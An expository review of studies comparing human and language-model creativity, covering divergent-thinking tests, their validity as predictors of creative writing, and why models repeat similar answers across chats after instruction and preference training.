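The largest comparisons use the Divergent Association Task because its word lists are quick to collect and a program can score them. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that the task mainly captures novelty. In *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2024) compared models with 100,000 people who had taken the test on its website, split equally between men and women and among five age groups. About 80% of these people lived in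 the United States. The researchers collected 500 lists from each model, each in a new chat, and scored them the same way as the human lists. GPT-4 scored above the human average, Gemini Pro level with it, and the other models below it.

According to the summary of this first version, models "can indeed surpass human capabilities" in divergent association and creative writing. But people's haikus and film synopses covered more semantic distance than those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

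Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) later published the study in a journal under the same title, adding models released up to June 2025 and drawing a more cautious conclusion. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people.

Shen and Uzzi (2026), in *Human versus Machine Creativity*, report that they and two colleagues compared about 10,000 people from four continents with 200,000 responses from AI models. People and models both averaged about 79, according to *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in HKU Bulletin, a magazine from the university of two of the four researchers. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 81.1 for more than 60 models, including GPT-5.4, and 78.4 for people. All ten models in AlienBench, including GPT-6 Astra,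 also beat its human average, but they probably wrote longer descriptions than people did.

Newer models have not consistently scored higher than older ones on these tests. GPT-4-turbo scored well below the older GPT-4 in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave 14 models the Alternative Uses Task and the Divergent Association Task, and found no evidence that scores had risen over time.

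### Why the results conflict

The table lists the main comparisons, including a 2023 study in which Haase and Hanel gave the Alternative Uses Task to 100 people and six chatbots, and Domanti and colleagues' test of 81 students and 81 ChatGPT-4o chats.

| Study | People | Models | Task and scoring | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and colleagues | 42 students | GPT-3 | Uses; raters and distance | People |
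| Koivisto and Grassini | 256 paid volunteers | Three chatbots | Uses; raters and distance | Chatbots |
| Haase and Hanel | 100 paid volunteers | Six chatbots | Uses; raters and an automatic judge | Neither |
| Guzik, Byrge and Gilde | 24 students and school data | ChatGPT-4 | Torrance test; publisher's scorers | ChatGPT-4 |
| Hubert and colleagues | 151 paid volunteers | GPT-4 | Uses, consequences and word lists; distance | GPT-4 |
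| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues | 100,000 website visitors | Models up to June 2025 | Word lists; distance | Several models |
| Domanti and colleagues | 81 students | ChatGPT-4o | Uses; raters | People, slightly |
| Shen and Uzzi | About 10,000 | Various | Word lists; distance | Neither |

Some of the conflict disappears when models are compared separately with average people and with the best people. Models vary less than people, so a model can score higher on average and still produce fewer outstanding answers. In Hubert and colleagues' word lists, the standard deviation of scores was 6.1 points for people and 3.1 for GPT-4. If both sets of scores followed a normal curve, GPT-4 would pass 90 points more often than people (3.7% against 1.7% of lists). Above about 92 points the order would reverse, and people would be roughly five times as likely as GPT-4 to pass 95. The true point where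 the order reverses is probably higher, because the human scores had a long tail only at the bottom.

Comparisons with "the most creative people" can also be unfair to the model. Domanti and colleagues split their students by originality, and ChatGPT-4o scored between the two halves, as any model close to the human average must. The students averaged about 2.04 overall, and the model averaged 1.99.

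Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' comparison with the top half of people has the same problem. If scores are normally distributed, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, which is higher than 79% of all scores. A model could outscore three people in four and still fall below that average. Some people also reach the top half by luck. If scores on two attempts correlated at .7, the same people would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean the next time, which is higher than about 71% of scores. A fairer test would select the top scorers on one attempt and compare the model with their scores on another.

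The choice of people matters just as much. At a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, GPT-4 averaged 85.6 on the Divergent Association Task and beat 72% of Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' website visitors. Hubert and colleagues' GPT-4 had a slightly lower average, 84.6, yet on a normal curve that would beat about 89% of their paid volunteers. The website visitors had heard of the test through the news, social media or friends, so they may have been more interested in doing well. (Hubert and colleagues also scored all the valid words instead of the first seven, but that should make little difference to an average distance.)

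Human ratings and automatic scores don't always rank the same system first. In Koivisto and Grassini's data, ratings and semantic distance correlated at .55. Raters scored ChatGPT-4 clearly higher than the other two chatbots, but the three chatbots' semantic distance scores did not differ significantly. Among the suggested uses for a box, raters preferred ChatGPT-4's "cat amusement park" to "cat playhouse", which both a person and ChatGPT-3.5 suggested. Semantic distance may not capture what makes the first idea funnier.

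Raters also disagree with one another. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) repeated Koivisto and Grassini's experiment with three briefly trained student assistants as raters. Agreement between the raters was only .41, where 1 is perfect, and it fell to .30 for the chatbots' answers.

That replication mainly tested whether 30 seconds had been too short. Half of the 100 people did the original task, while the other half had two minutes per object and instructions saying that quality and quantity both mattered. The chatbots outscored the people doing the original task on both average and best answers. They also scored higher on average than the people given more time, but the difference in best answers was no longer significant. The chatbots' best scores hardly changed between the two tasks.

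People's best ideas therefore improve when they have more time, better instructions or both. Carolus and colleagues changed the two together, so their experiment can't separate the effects. A non-significant difference among 50 people also doesn't show that the two sides were equal.

Even with identical instructions, the test would differ for students and chatbots, because a three-minute time limit puts pressure only on the students. Small differences in wording can also change what counts as a good answer. Hubert and colleagues told both people and AI that ideas could be silly or impractical, whereas *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) asks models for "feasible" uses of a rope. A model that follows the second prompt will leave out some of its strangest ideas.

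Researchers can also adjust a model in ways that have no human equivalent. Raising the temperature increased GPT-4's score on the Divergent Association Task, and so did telling it to choose words with varied etymologies, a hint the 100,000 people did not get. If a researcher tries ten prompts and reports the best result, the model has in effect had ten attempts.

Payment probably affects effort. Koivisto and Grassini paid people a flat £2 for about 13 minutes, and Hubert and colleagues paid a flat $8 for about 35 minutes, so a more original idea earned nothing extra. In 7% of Koivisto and Grassini's trials, a person's best idea scored below 2 out of 5, while no chatbot's best idea scored that low. Such answers lower the human average, although the chatbots still scored higher after Koivisto and Grassini excluded the lowest-scoring people.

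In the table, chatbots tend to beat paid volunteers and lose to students, possibly because the students tried harder. Domanti and colleagues' students, for example, gave their answers aloud to a researcher in a quiet room, which makes it harder to stop trying. But the pattern is uncertain, because Stevenson and colleagues' students faced a much weaker model than any tested later, and Guzik's 24 students lost. To isolate the effect of effort, a study would have to give one group a bonus for original ideas and compare both groups with the same model.

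Models may also have seen good answers before the test, because the classic tasks are decades old and many published papers contain examples. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of this research, therefore advises treating GPT-4's lead over Hubert and colleagues' volunteers as an upper limit until someone repeats the comparison with tasks newer than the model. People can also recall answers they have seen before, such as a clever use for a brick, but they have read far less than the models have.

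### Five hundred answers from one model

Most of these studies treat each chat as if it were a person. Hubert and colleagues compared 151 people with 151 sessions, and Koivisto and Grassini entered each session in their statistics as an individual participant. But 151 people have 151 different memories and upbringings, while 151 sessions of GPT-4 run the same model. A person's score has three parts:

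score = average of all people + this person's difference from it + luck on the day

Scores from repeated sessions of one model vary only around that model's own average. The closest human equivalent would be to test one person 151 times and wipe their memory after each test. Those scores would also vary less than the scores of 151 different people, so the narrow range of a model's results is partly a consequence of the study design.

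Even after pooling several models, Shen and Uzzi's team found that AI scores covered a narrower range than human scores. The AI scores ran from about 70 to 85 and the human scores from about 35 to 95, even though the team had about 20 times as many AI responses as people and a larger sample normally has a wider range.

Extra sessions give a more precise average for one model, but they say little about AI systems in general. Suppose a study tests K models n times each. If the models' true averages differ with a standard deviation of τ, and repeated answers from one model vary with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the overall average is

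SE = √(τ²/K + σ²/(Kn))

If a study tests three models with 11 sessions each, as Koivisto and Grassini's did, and τ and σ are both 3 points on the Divergent Association Task, the standard error is 1.8 points. Running 1,000 sessions per model would reduce it only to 1.7, because there would still be only three models. Treating the 33 sessions as 33 unrelated participants would give 0.7 and greatly overstate the result's certainty. Koivisto and Grassini's study may have had fewer than three independent models, since ChatGPT-3.5 and Copy.ai both used versions of GPT-3.

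This objection doesn't apply to a narrower claim about how GPT-4 scores with a certain prompt and temperature. Separate chats are practically independent, so 500 of them are a good sample for estimating that score. But the result isn't a comparison between two populations of minds.

A high percentile for each answer does not show that a model produces a wide range of ideas. Suppose 100 people each give one use for a brick, and raters score the ideas from 1 to 5. Ninety people score 3.5 or less, and the other ten score 4 or more, each with a different idea. A researcher then asks one model the same question in 100 separate chats. It suggests heating the brick to warm a bed 94 times, to warm the feet four times and to warm plates twice. The raters give all three ideas 3.8. Each of the model's answers therefore outscores 90 of the 100 people, but together they contain only three ideas, fewer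 than the ten highest-scoring people gave.

| | 100 people | 100 chats with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the people beaten | About half | 90% |
| Different ideas | 40 | 3 |
| Chance that two random answers contain the same idea | 2.4% | 88% |
| Different ideas rated 4 or higher | 10 | 0 |

(The human figures assume that 20 of the ideas came from four people each and 20 from one person each.)

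Each of the model's answers is better than those of 90 of the 100 people, and this lead would be statistically significant. But if 100 employees each asked the model for an idea before a meeting, 94 would bring the same one, the bed warmer. If they had thought for themselves, they would have brought 40 different ideas, ten of them better than anything the model suggested.

Rarity scoring wouldn't reveal the repetition either if the reference population contained only people.

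Real results can come close to this example. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of any model in Schapiro and colleagues' study, and 39 of its 40 lists contained the word "quasar". In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) found that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people on the same task when it used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. With that method, a model should give the same list every time it gets the same prompt, so the 96% figure describes only one list of words.

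## Do novelty scores predict creative work?

People who do well on tests of divergent thinking tend to achieve slightly more in creative fields (the correlation is about .2). Among language models, higher scores on the Divergent Association Task correlate with better creative writing, sometimes strongly. In the largest study of models, none of the four tests clearly predicted how varied a model's answers are.

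These findings concern validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies the idea to AI benchmarks, separates several kinds. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance, convergent validity if they agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't agree with tests of something else. Originality scores that correlate at .90 with fluency lack discriminant validity.

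### The record in people

Psychologists usually measure creative achievement by asking people to report their own. In one widely used questionnaire, people report how far they have got in each of ten fields, such as dance and scientific discovery, on a scale from no training to awards or published work. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that put the correlation between divergent thinking and self-reported creative achievement at .17 and .22. If the correlation is .2 and both scores follow a normal curve, a person in the top half on the test has a 56% chance of being in the top half for achievement. Most of the studies behind the lower figure collected both scores at the same time, so they don't show that the test predicts later achievement.

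The evidence for the Divergent Association Task is less direct. Its designers found that it correlated with the Alternative Uses Task at about .32 to .51. If the Divergent Association Task were related to achievement only through the Alternative Uses Task, its correlation with achievement would be about a fifth as large, or .06 to .10.

Intelligence tests do roughly as well as tests of divergent thinking. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found an average correlation of .16 across 30 studies. The two kinds of test also overlap, with a correlation of .25 in the 112 studies that Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*. These figures allow a rough estimate of what divergent thinking adds once intelligence has explained what it can:

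remaining correlation = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

Here v is the correlation between the test and achievement, R the correlation between intelligence and achievement, and a the correlation between the test and intelligence. With v = .17, R = .16 and a = .25, the result is .13. With v = .22, it is .18. The correlation between the test and achievement is therefore small, but most of it remains after accounting for intelligence.

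Some psychologists think the link between novelty scores and creative work is weak because there is no general creative ability. *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution* (Baer, 2008) cites earlier studies in which judges rated work by the same people in different fields. Ratings in one field did little to predict ratings in another, and the small correlations tended to vanish after Baer removed the effect of intelligence. If being creative in poetry doesn't help with cooking or teaching, a general test of creativity can't be valid, however one scores it.

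Baer also objected to how Silvia and several co-authors had validated their ratings of people's answers. They had used personality scores and college majors, giving students in the arts a 1 for creativity and everybody else a 0. By that standard, a student of clothing design is more creative than a student of mathematics. Baer would have preferred to have experts rate stories or collages made by the students.

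In their rejoinder, Silvia and colleagues agreed that one study can't settle validity, but suspected that the true effects are larger and that measurement error obscures them. Random error does lower a correlation, by a known amount:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the achievement measure)

If the reliabilities were .6 and .7, an observed correlation of .2 would correspond to a true correlation of .31. For the true correlation to be .5, both reliabilities would have to be as low as .4. Measurement error can therefore explain part of the weak observed correlation, but the true correlation could be strong only if the measures were very unreliable.

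The scoring method may matter too. *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?* (2014) scored one short version of the Torrance tests in two ways. Scores based on the manual correlated with creative achievement at .15, which was not significant, while judges' scores correlated at .32. This only weakly favours Silvia's side of the argument, because the 95% intervals (−.04 to .36 and .15 to .47) overlap substantially.

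As a compromise, Silvia and colleagues also suggested that divergent thinking may be a general trait that matters only for beginners. An experienced novelist relies on planning, knowledge of the field and methods of revision that a student has not yet learned, so a talent for listing uses for a brick may separate good beginners from weak ones without predicting how well professionals do. Nearly all samples in creativity research consist of schoolchildren, students and other people without much training in a creative field.

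### Why models need their own evidence

A vocabulary test is a good guide to how well a child reads because children who know more words have usually read more. This link doesn't hold for a dictionary, which would get full marks without being able to read.

A test's validity therefore depends on the population taking it. Psychologists validate a test on a sample of people who represent its intended takers, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, and no such sample includes a language model. Schapiro and colleagues give the example of the digit span test, which counts how many digits a person can repeat from memory. It helps to measure human intelligence because working memory limits what people can do. A model can copy a long string of digits from its prompt, which reveals little about its intelligence.

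The Divergent Association Task could fail in the same way. A person who thinks of very different words may have a mind that wanders widely, which could also help them write a story. A model with the same score might instead have memorised a list of distant words or learned a procedure for finding them. Even a simple word-picking program outscores the average person and the average model.

### Fifty-five models and seven benchmarks

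Schapiro and colleagues tested whether such scores predict anything in models. They gave four tests to 55 models from ten developers and compared the results with seven existing benchmarks of creative work. Two of the tests are variants of the Divergent Association Task or close relatives of it, and one has right answers:

- **Divergent Association Task.** The model names ten nouns that differ as much as possible.
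- **Conditional Divergent Association Task.** The ten nouns must also relate to a cue word. For "rock", a model might answer stone, guitar, geology and cradle.
- **Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE).** The model starts from a seed word and writes three chains of 20 words, each prompted only by the word before it, such as rock, stone, pebble, beach, sand, hourglass, time. The score is the average distance between each word and all the earlier words in its chain.
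- **Remote Associates Test.** The model finds one word that links three others. For cottage, swiss and cake, the answer is cheese.

Three of the benchmarks measure creative writing. In Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two replies to their own prompts. In EQ-Bench, a Claude model compares replies to 32 prompts. In Mazur's benchmark, several models grade short stories that must include certain characters, objects and motives.

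The table shows how the tests correlated with these benchmarks. The "adjusted" columns show the correlations after controlling for general capability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

| Test | Arena, raw | Arena, adjusted | EQ-Bench, raw | EQ-Bench, adjusted | Mazur, raw | Mazur, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task | .49 | .39 | .76 | .53 | .61 | .68 |
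| PACE | .71 | .41 | .71 | .30 | .76 | .52 |
| Remote Associates Test | .62 | .15 | .44 | .08 | .51 | .28 |
| Conditional task | .00 | .01 | .04 | .01 | .29 | .39 |

All the raw correlations are significant except those for the conditional task. After the adjustment, only the Divergent Association Task still correlates significantly with all three benchmarks, while PACE still does with Arena and Mazur.

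The raw correlation of .76 for models is hard to compare with the .2 found in people. A model's score on the word task averages up to 120 lists, which removes most of the chance variation, whereas a person usually writes one list. The models also differ more in ability than a class of students does, ranging from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-5.4. And the benchmarks grade short pieces of writing rather than counting prizes and publications over many years.

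Part of the correlation may also come from the judges. A model that often uses rare nouns will do well on the word task, and an AI judge may give higher scores to stories full of them. The word task's raw correlation was lowest on Arena, the only one of the three benchmarks with human judges. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

The scores also depend on the model of word meaning. The figures in the table average three such models. With GloVe alone, the model used to score people, the adjusted correlations for the word task fall to .29 on Arena and .31 on EQ-Bench, and only the correlation of .55 on Mazur's benchmark is significant.

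### Removing general capability

Better models tend to do better at everything, so almost any hard test will correlate with almost any benchmark. To account for this, Schapiro and colleagues predicted each model's writing score from its MMLU-Pro score, then checked whether the creativity test could predict the difference between the actual and predicted scores. They call the result specificity and calculate it with the same formula as the human estimate above, using MMLU-Pro in place of an intelligence test.

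The Remote Associates Test's correlation with Arena fell the most, from .62 to .15, which implies that the test correlates with MMLU-Pro at roughly .63. This makes sense because each item has one right answer, and a model finds it by having learned many English phrases. Larger and better-trained models have learned more of them. Llama 3.2 1B solved none of the 30 items, while a dozen models solved 28 or 29. Some models may also have been trained on the answers, since the items come from a set that psychologists published in 2003.

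So many models score near full marks that the test can't separate the best ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both solved 28 items, but their EQ-Bench ratings are 1,484 and 2,019. An extended test with harder items might keep more of its correlation with writing.

The adjustment may not remove all general progress, because MMLU-Pro no longer separates the newest models well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 both score .87 on it, but 4.6 scores 214 points higher on EQ-Bench and 3 points higher on the Divergent Association Task. Those gains could reflect greater creativity or a general improvement that MMLU-Pro misses. If more capable models really are more creative, the adjustment also removes some of the difference in creativity, much as controlling for fluency may do in people.

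Schapiro and colleagues also worked out how specific a valid test can be. Suppose a test has a raw correlation of v with a benchmark, and the benchmark correlates with capability at R. The three correlations between test, benchmark and capability have to be consistent with one another. A test that closely follows the benchmark must therefore also follow capability to some extent. For positive v, this gives

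specificity ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

Arena scores correlate with MMLU-Pro at .87. A perfect predictor of Arena scores would have v = 1, so the second term is zero and the limit is √(1 − .87²) = .49. Even a perfect predictor would look only moderately specific, because Arena mostly measures general capability.

The limit matters much less for imperfect tests. PACE's raw correlation of .71 gives a limit of .96, but PACE reached only .41. The Divergent Association Task's raw correlation of .49 gives a limit of almost 1, but the task reached only .39. The formula is a reason not to expect a test to be both highly valid and highly specific on a benchmark like Arena, but it doesn't explain why today's tests fall short.

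Outside creative writing, capability explained most of the novelty scores' success at predicting performance. On Kombine, which asks models to invent concepts by combining unrelated things, adjusting for capability lowered PACE's correlation from .70 to .22 and the Divergent Association Task's from .69 to .32. On LiveIdeaBench, where a model proposes a research idea from a single keyword, only PACE had a significant correlation before adjustment, and it fell from .44 to .28. None of the four adjusted correlations was significant on either benchmark.

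### High scores and repeated words

The other two benchmarks, Hivemind and NoveltyBench, measure how varied a model's answers are when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. No test had a significant overall correlation with either benchmark, including the Divergent Association Task, which might be expected to do best because it asks for variety. Its raw correlations were .30 and .06, neither significant, and adjusting for capability changed them to −.01 and .08.

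With only 25 models, the 95% interval around the .30 correlation runs from about −.11 to .62, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The word lists are more persuasive. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, used "quasar" in nearly every list, including all 40 at the highest temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, used "justice" in every list at every temperature.

The task measures distances only within a list, so it doesn't penalise a model for writing one excellent list and repeating it. Schapiro and colleagues call the ability to produce a good single output point creativity and the ability to produce varied outputs distributional creativity, and they describe a model that has one without the other as jagged. High scores don't require repetition, however. Cohere's Command R+ ranked 14th of 55 and used 351 different words out of a possible 400, compared with GPT-5.4's 98.

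In a comparison of five models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, each version wrote 40 lists. The two abilities moved in opposite directions after tuning.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Different words before | Different words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 |
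| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 |

The loss of variety is a firmer result than the rise in scores, because it occurred in all five models. The average score rose by 4 points, but Gemma accounted for more than half of that and Qwen's score fell. Llama 3.2 3B is the most extreme case. After tuning, it wrote nearly the same list 40 times, with "basket" in every one, and still averaged 84.0, above the human average of 78.4.

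### Adding a cue word

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* raises a different objection to the Divergent Association Task: a procedure that ignores the question gets the best score. Its researchers drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and scored them with a newer model of word meaning. No family of language models beat the random words at any temperature.

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both new and appropriate, and random words have nothing to be appropriate to. The researchers therefore designed the conditional task, which adds a cue. When the cue was "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash began its list with fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole and difference. The score for novelty is the usual average distance between the words. A second score measures how close the words are to the cue:

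appropriateness = average of 100 × (1 + cos(cue, word))

The novelty and appropriateness scores conflict, since words that are all close to the cue can't be far from each other. A model passes the appropriateness test if its average appropriateness over all 539 cues is significantly higher than that of random words, and its final score is then its novelty alone.

Every model passed, which is not surprising. With 539 cues and 500 random lists, an advantage of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough, even at the strict significance level of .001. Beyond that point, more relevance doesn't raise a model's score, but drifting away from the cue can. The gate applies to a model's average, so a few absurd lists won't matter. But when Schapiro and colleagues repeated the task with 50 cues, Qwen3 14B failed the gate at every temperature despite having one of the highest novelty scores.

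In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, smaller and faster models generally scored higher than advanced ones, which kept closer to the cue. The researchers suspect that training for helpfulness and safety makes models more conservative, but they did not test this. They also collected 99 lists from 11 people, too few people for a firm comparison. The smaller models came closer to these people in novelty, and many advanced models kept more strictly to the cue than the people did.

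Smaller models do not consistently score higher than larger ones. In Schapiro and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini scored 71.5 and GPT-4o scored 66.3, but GPT-5.4 scored 68.6, higher than its mini version (65.5) and its nano version (63.2).

The conditional task is closer to the definition of creativity than the original task, but it predicted creative writing less well. Its raw correlations with Arena and EQ-Bench were near zero. Appropriateness alone, which the task uses only as a gate, correlated at .50 with Arena and .42 with EQ-Bench, and the Arena correlation stayed significant after adjusting for capability.

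The test was the best predictor of good writing, even though random words would score near the top. All 55 models were trying to follow the instructions, and among them a higher score may reflect a larger vocabulary or a better grasp of meaning, which also help with writing a story. A random word generator has neither. Adding one to the sample would lower the correlation, because it would have one of the highest test scores and the worst stories.

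### How much can 55 models show?

Few models had scores on every benchmark. Arena covered 54 models, EQ-Bench 35, and Mazur's benchmark 21. With 21 models, the 95% interval around the word task's correlation of .61 runs from about .24 to .82, so the true correlation could be modest or very strong. The adjusted figures are often even less certain, because some models had no MMLU-Pro score.

For scientific ideas, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about .56 or more. Divergent thinking has a correlation of .2 with achievement in people, and detecting one that small would take almost 200 models. A test that predicted models' scientific ideas equally well would probably have looked useless in this study.

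Checking many pairs can also produce false links by chance. The main results contain 84 correlations, counting the two parts of the conditional task separately. About four would be significant at the 5% level even if no test predicted anything. Because 22 were, chance does not explain the overall pattern, but borderline results such as the adjusted .39 on Arena need repeating with other models.

New models won't necessarily add much independent evidence. Sixteen of the 55 models come from OpenAI, including several sizes of the same generation, and they probably share training data and methods. If a company's methods improve both word lists and stories, all its models will show the link, and the study will count one cause up to 16 times.

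## Why can a model give original answers and still repeat itself?

A model can give nearly everyone who asks the same answer, even one that few people would think of. Each answer is original on its own, and the repetition shows up only across many answers to the same prompt. Training encourages this repetition by making the most favoured answer more likely each time. In the most direct comparison with people, three models each did three creative tasks, and all nine sets of answers were less varied than people's.

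### One answer and ten answers

*NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) shows five replies GPT-4o gave when asked for the best car to buy in 2023. All five recommend a Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, which is a sensible choice. Eight people named eight different cars, from a Honda Civic to a Rivian.

A model draws each answer from a probability distribution. If it gives idea i with probability qᵢ, then for separate chats

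chance that two chats give the same idea = Σ qᵢ²

expected number of different ideas in k chats = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ]

Suppose a model gives one idea 80% of the time and each of 20 others 1% of the time. Two chats then produce the same idea 64% of the time, and ten chats produce 2.9 different ideas on average, although the model can produce 21. A single chat would most likely show the main idea, and you couldn't tell from it how often that idea recurs.

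A crowd's variety comes mostly from differences between its members. If eight people each have a different favourite car and always name it, the group gives eight different answers even though each person never changes their answer. A model has to produce all that variety from one distribution.

### How training narrows the answers

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. This does not have to reduce variety. If 40% of the relevant texts compare time to a river, the best prediction gives that comparison a probability of 40%. This kind of training favours a single response per prompt only if the data contain one response per prompt, as is common in the later stage where models learn from example conversations, although Zhang and colleagues write that the preference is inherent to the training.

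Training on human preferences narrows the distribution more directly. A reward model, a program that imitates human ratings, scores the answers, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring ones without straying too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where a small β lets the model stray further. Suppose ten answers are equally likely and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 points above the other nine. With β = 0.1, that answer's share rises from 10% to 69%. A slight preference becomes a habit.

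Reward models may well have such preferences among equally good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. The reward models' scores agreed less with these ratings among answers that people considered about equally good. Part of that drop occurs because correlations shrink when scores cover a narrower range, but under the formula, even a small difference in reward is enough to favour one answer.

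Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their later training. The semantic distance between the two models' answers was .252 after training on example conversations. It fell to .172 after preference training and to .164 after a last stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Vocabulary on the word task also fell by two-thirds in the five models that Schapiro and colleagues compared before and after instruction tuning. However, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 became less alike in their use of headings and in how they open and close a reply.

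The reason models from different companies agree is less clear. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping text scraped from the web, similar prediction tasks and similar later training. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. These explanations are plausible, but companies keep their training data private, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

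Asking the same question also makes a model's answers more alike, because each chat begins from the same starting point. People answer from their own circumstances. One of the eight people answered the car question with the Mazda their household had bought, calling it the best value per dollar. A model that has no information about the user lacks this source of variation between chats.

### NoveltyBench

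Zhang and colleagues built NoveltyBench to count how many useful alternatives a model offers. It has 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the other 100, which ask for random choices (a roll of a 20-sided die), facts with many right answers (a capital city in Africa), creative writing and opinions.

Each model answers a prompt ten times in separate chats. Two answers count as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as different. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. A program then compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group and starts a new group if the answer matches none of them. The number of groups is the model's score for distinct answers.

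A second score, utility, adds quality. It assumes that a user who has seen an answer asks for another with probability p = .8, and that a repeated answer is worth nothing:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, or 0 if an earlier answer was equivalent. A model that gives the same answer of quality 8 ten times has a utility of 1.8, while a model that gives ten different answers of that quality has a utility of 8.

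| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest models gave the most distinct answers, but Llama 3.2 1B's answers were often poor, which kept its utility low. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models within a family are often less diverse, with exceptions. The largest Llama was more diverse than the 70-billion-parameter version (2.49), and GPT-4o was more diverse than GPT-4o mini (2.65).

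The counts are rough because the classifier makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report its accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers a fifth of the time, a model that gave the same idea ten times would appear to have given about two different ideas. The ranking of models is more reliable than the counts if the errors affect all models alike.

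Eight of the paper's authors supplied the human answers. Zhang and colleagues treat the diversity of these answers as a lower limit because all eight people worked or studied at one institution. However, the eight also knew what the benchmark was for, which may have encouraged unusual answers. On the 100 handwritten prompts, three leading models gave less varied answers than these eight people did. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original increased variety only slightly. Showing each model its earlier answers and asking for a different one raised all three to about the human level.

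The models could therefore produce the alternatives but rarely did so unprompted. This remedy works for one user in one long chat but does little for a thousand users who each ask once. GENIE also found that second stories produced this way were barely more novel than the first ones when compared with other models' stories.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues asked whether switching to another model would help. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that users had sent to a chatbot, chose 100, and gave those 100 to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times. They report results for 25 of the models in detail. They measured similarity as the cosine between two replies' vectors.

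For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 replies had an average similarity above .8. Replies from two different models averaged between .71 and .82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, used several of the same phrases in their advertisements for an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues call this similarity within and between models an "Artificial Hivemind".

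Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities lack a proper comparison. The original study compared them with replies to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only .1 to .2. Any two sensible replies to the same request will be closer than that, since they share a topic and often a format. (Jiang and colleagues' revised paper accepts that the figure only illustrates the scale.)

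A stricter comparison uses replies to the same request that contain different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in the original data and measured a typical similarity of .70 to .72. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20 to 32% of these pairs exceeded .8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded .8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity thus comes from answering the same request, but that doesn't explain all of it, since same-request pairs overall exceeded .8 two to three times as often as those with different ideas.

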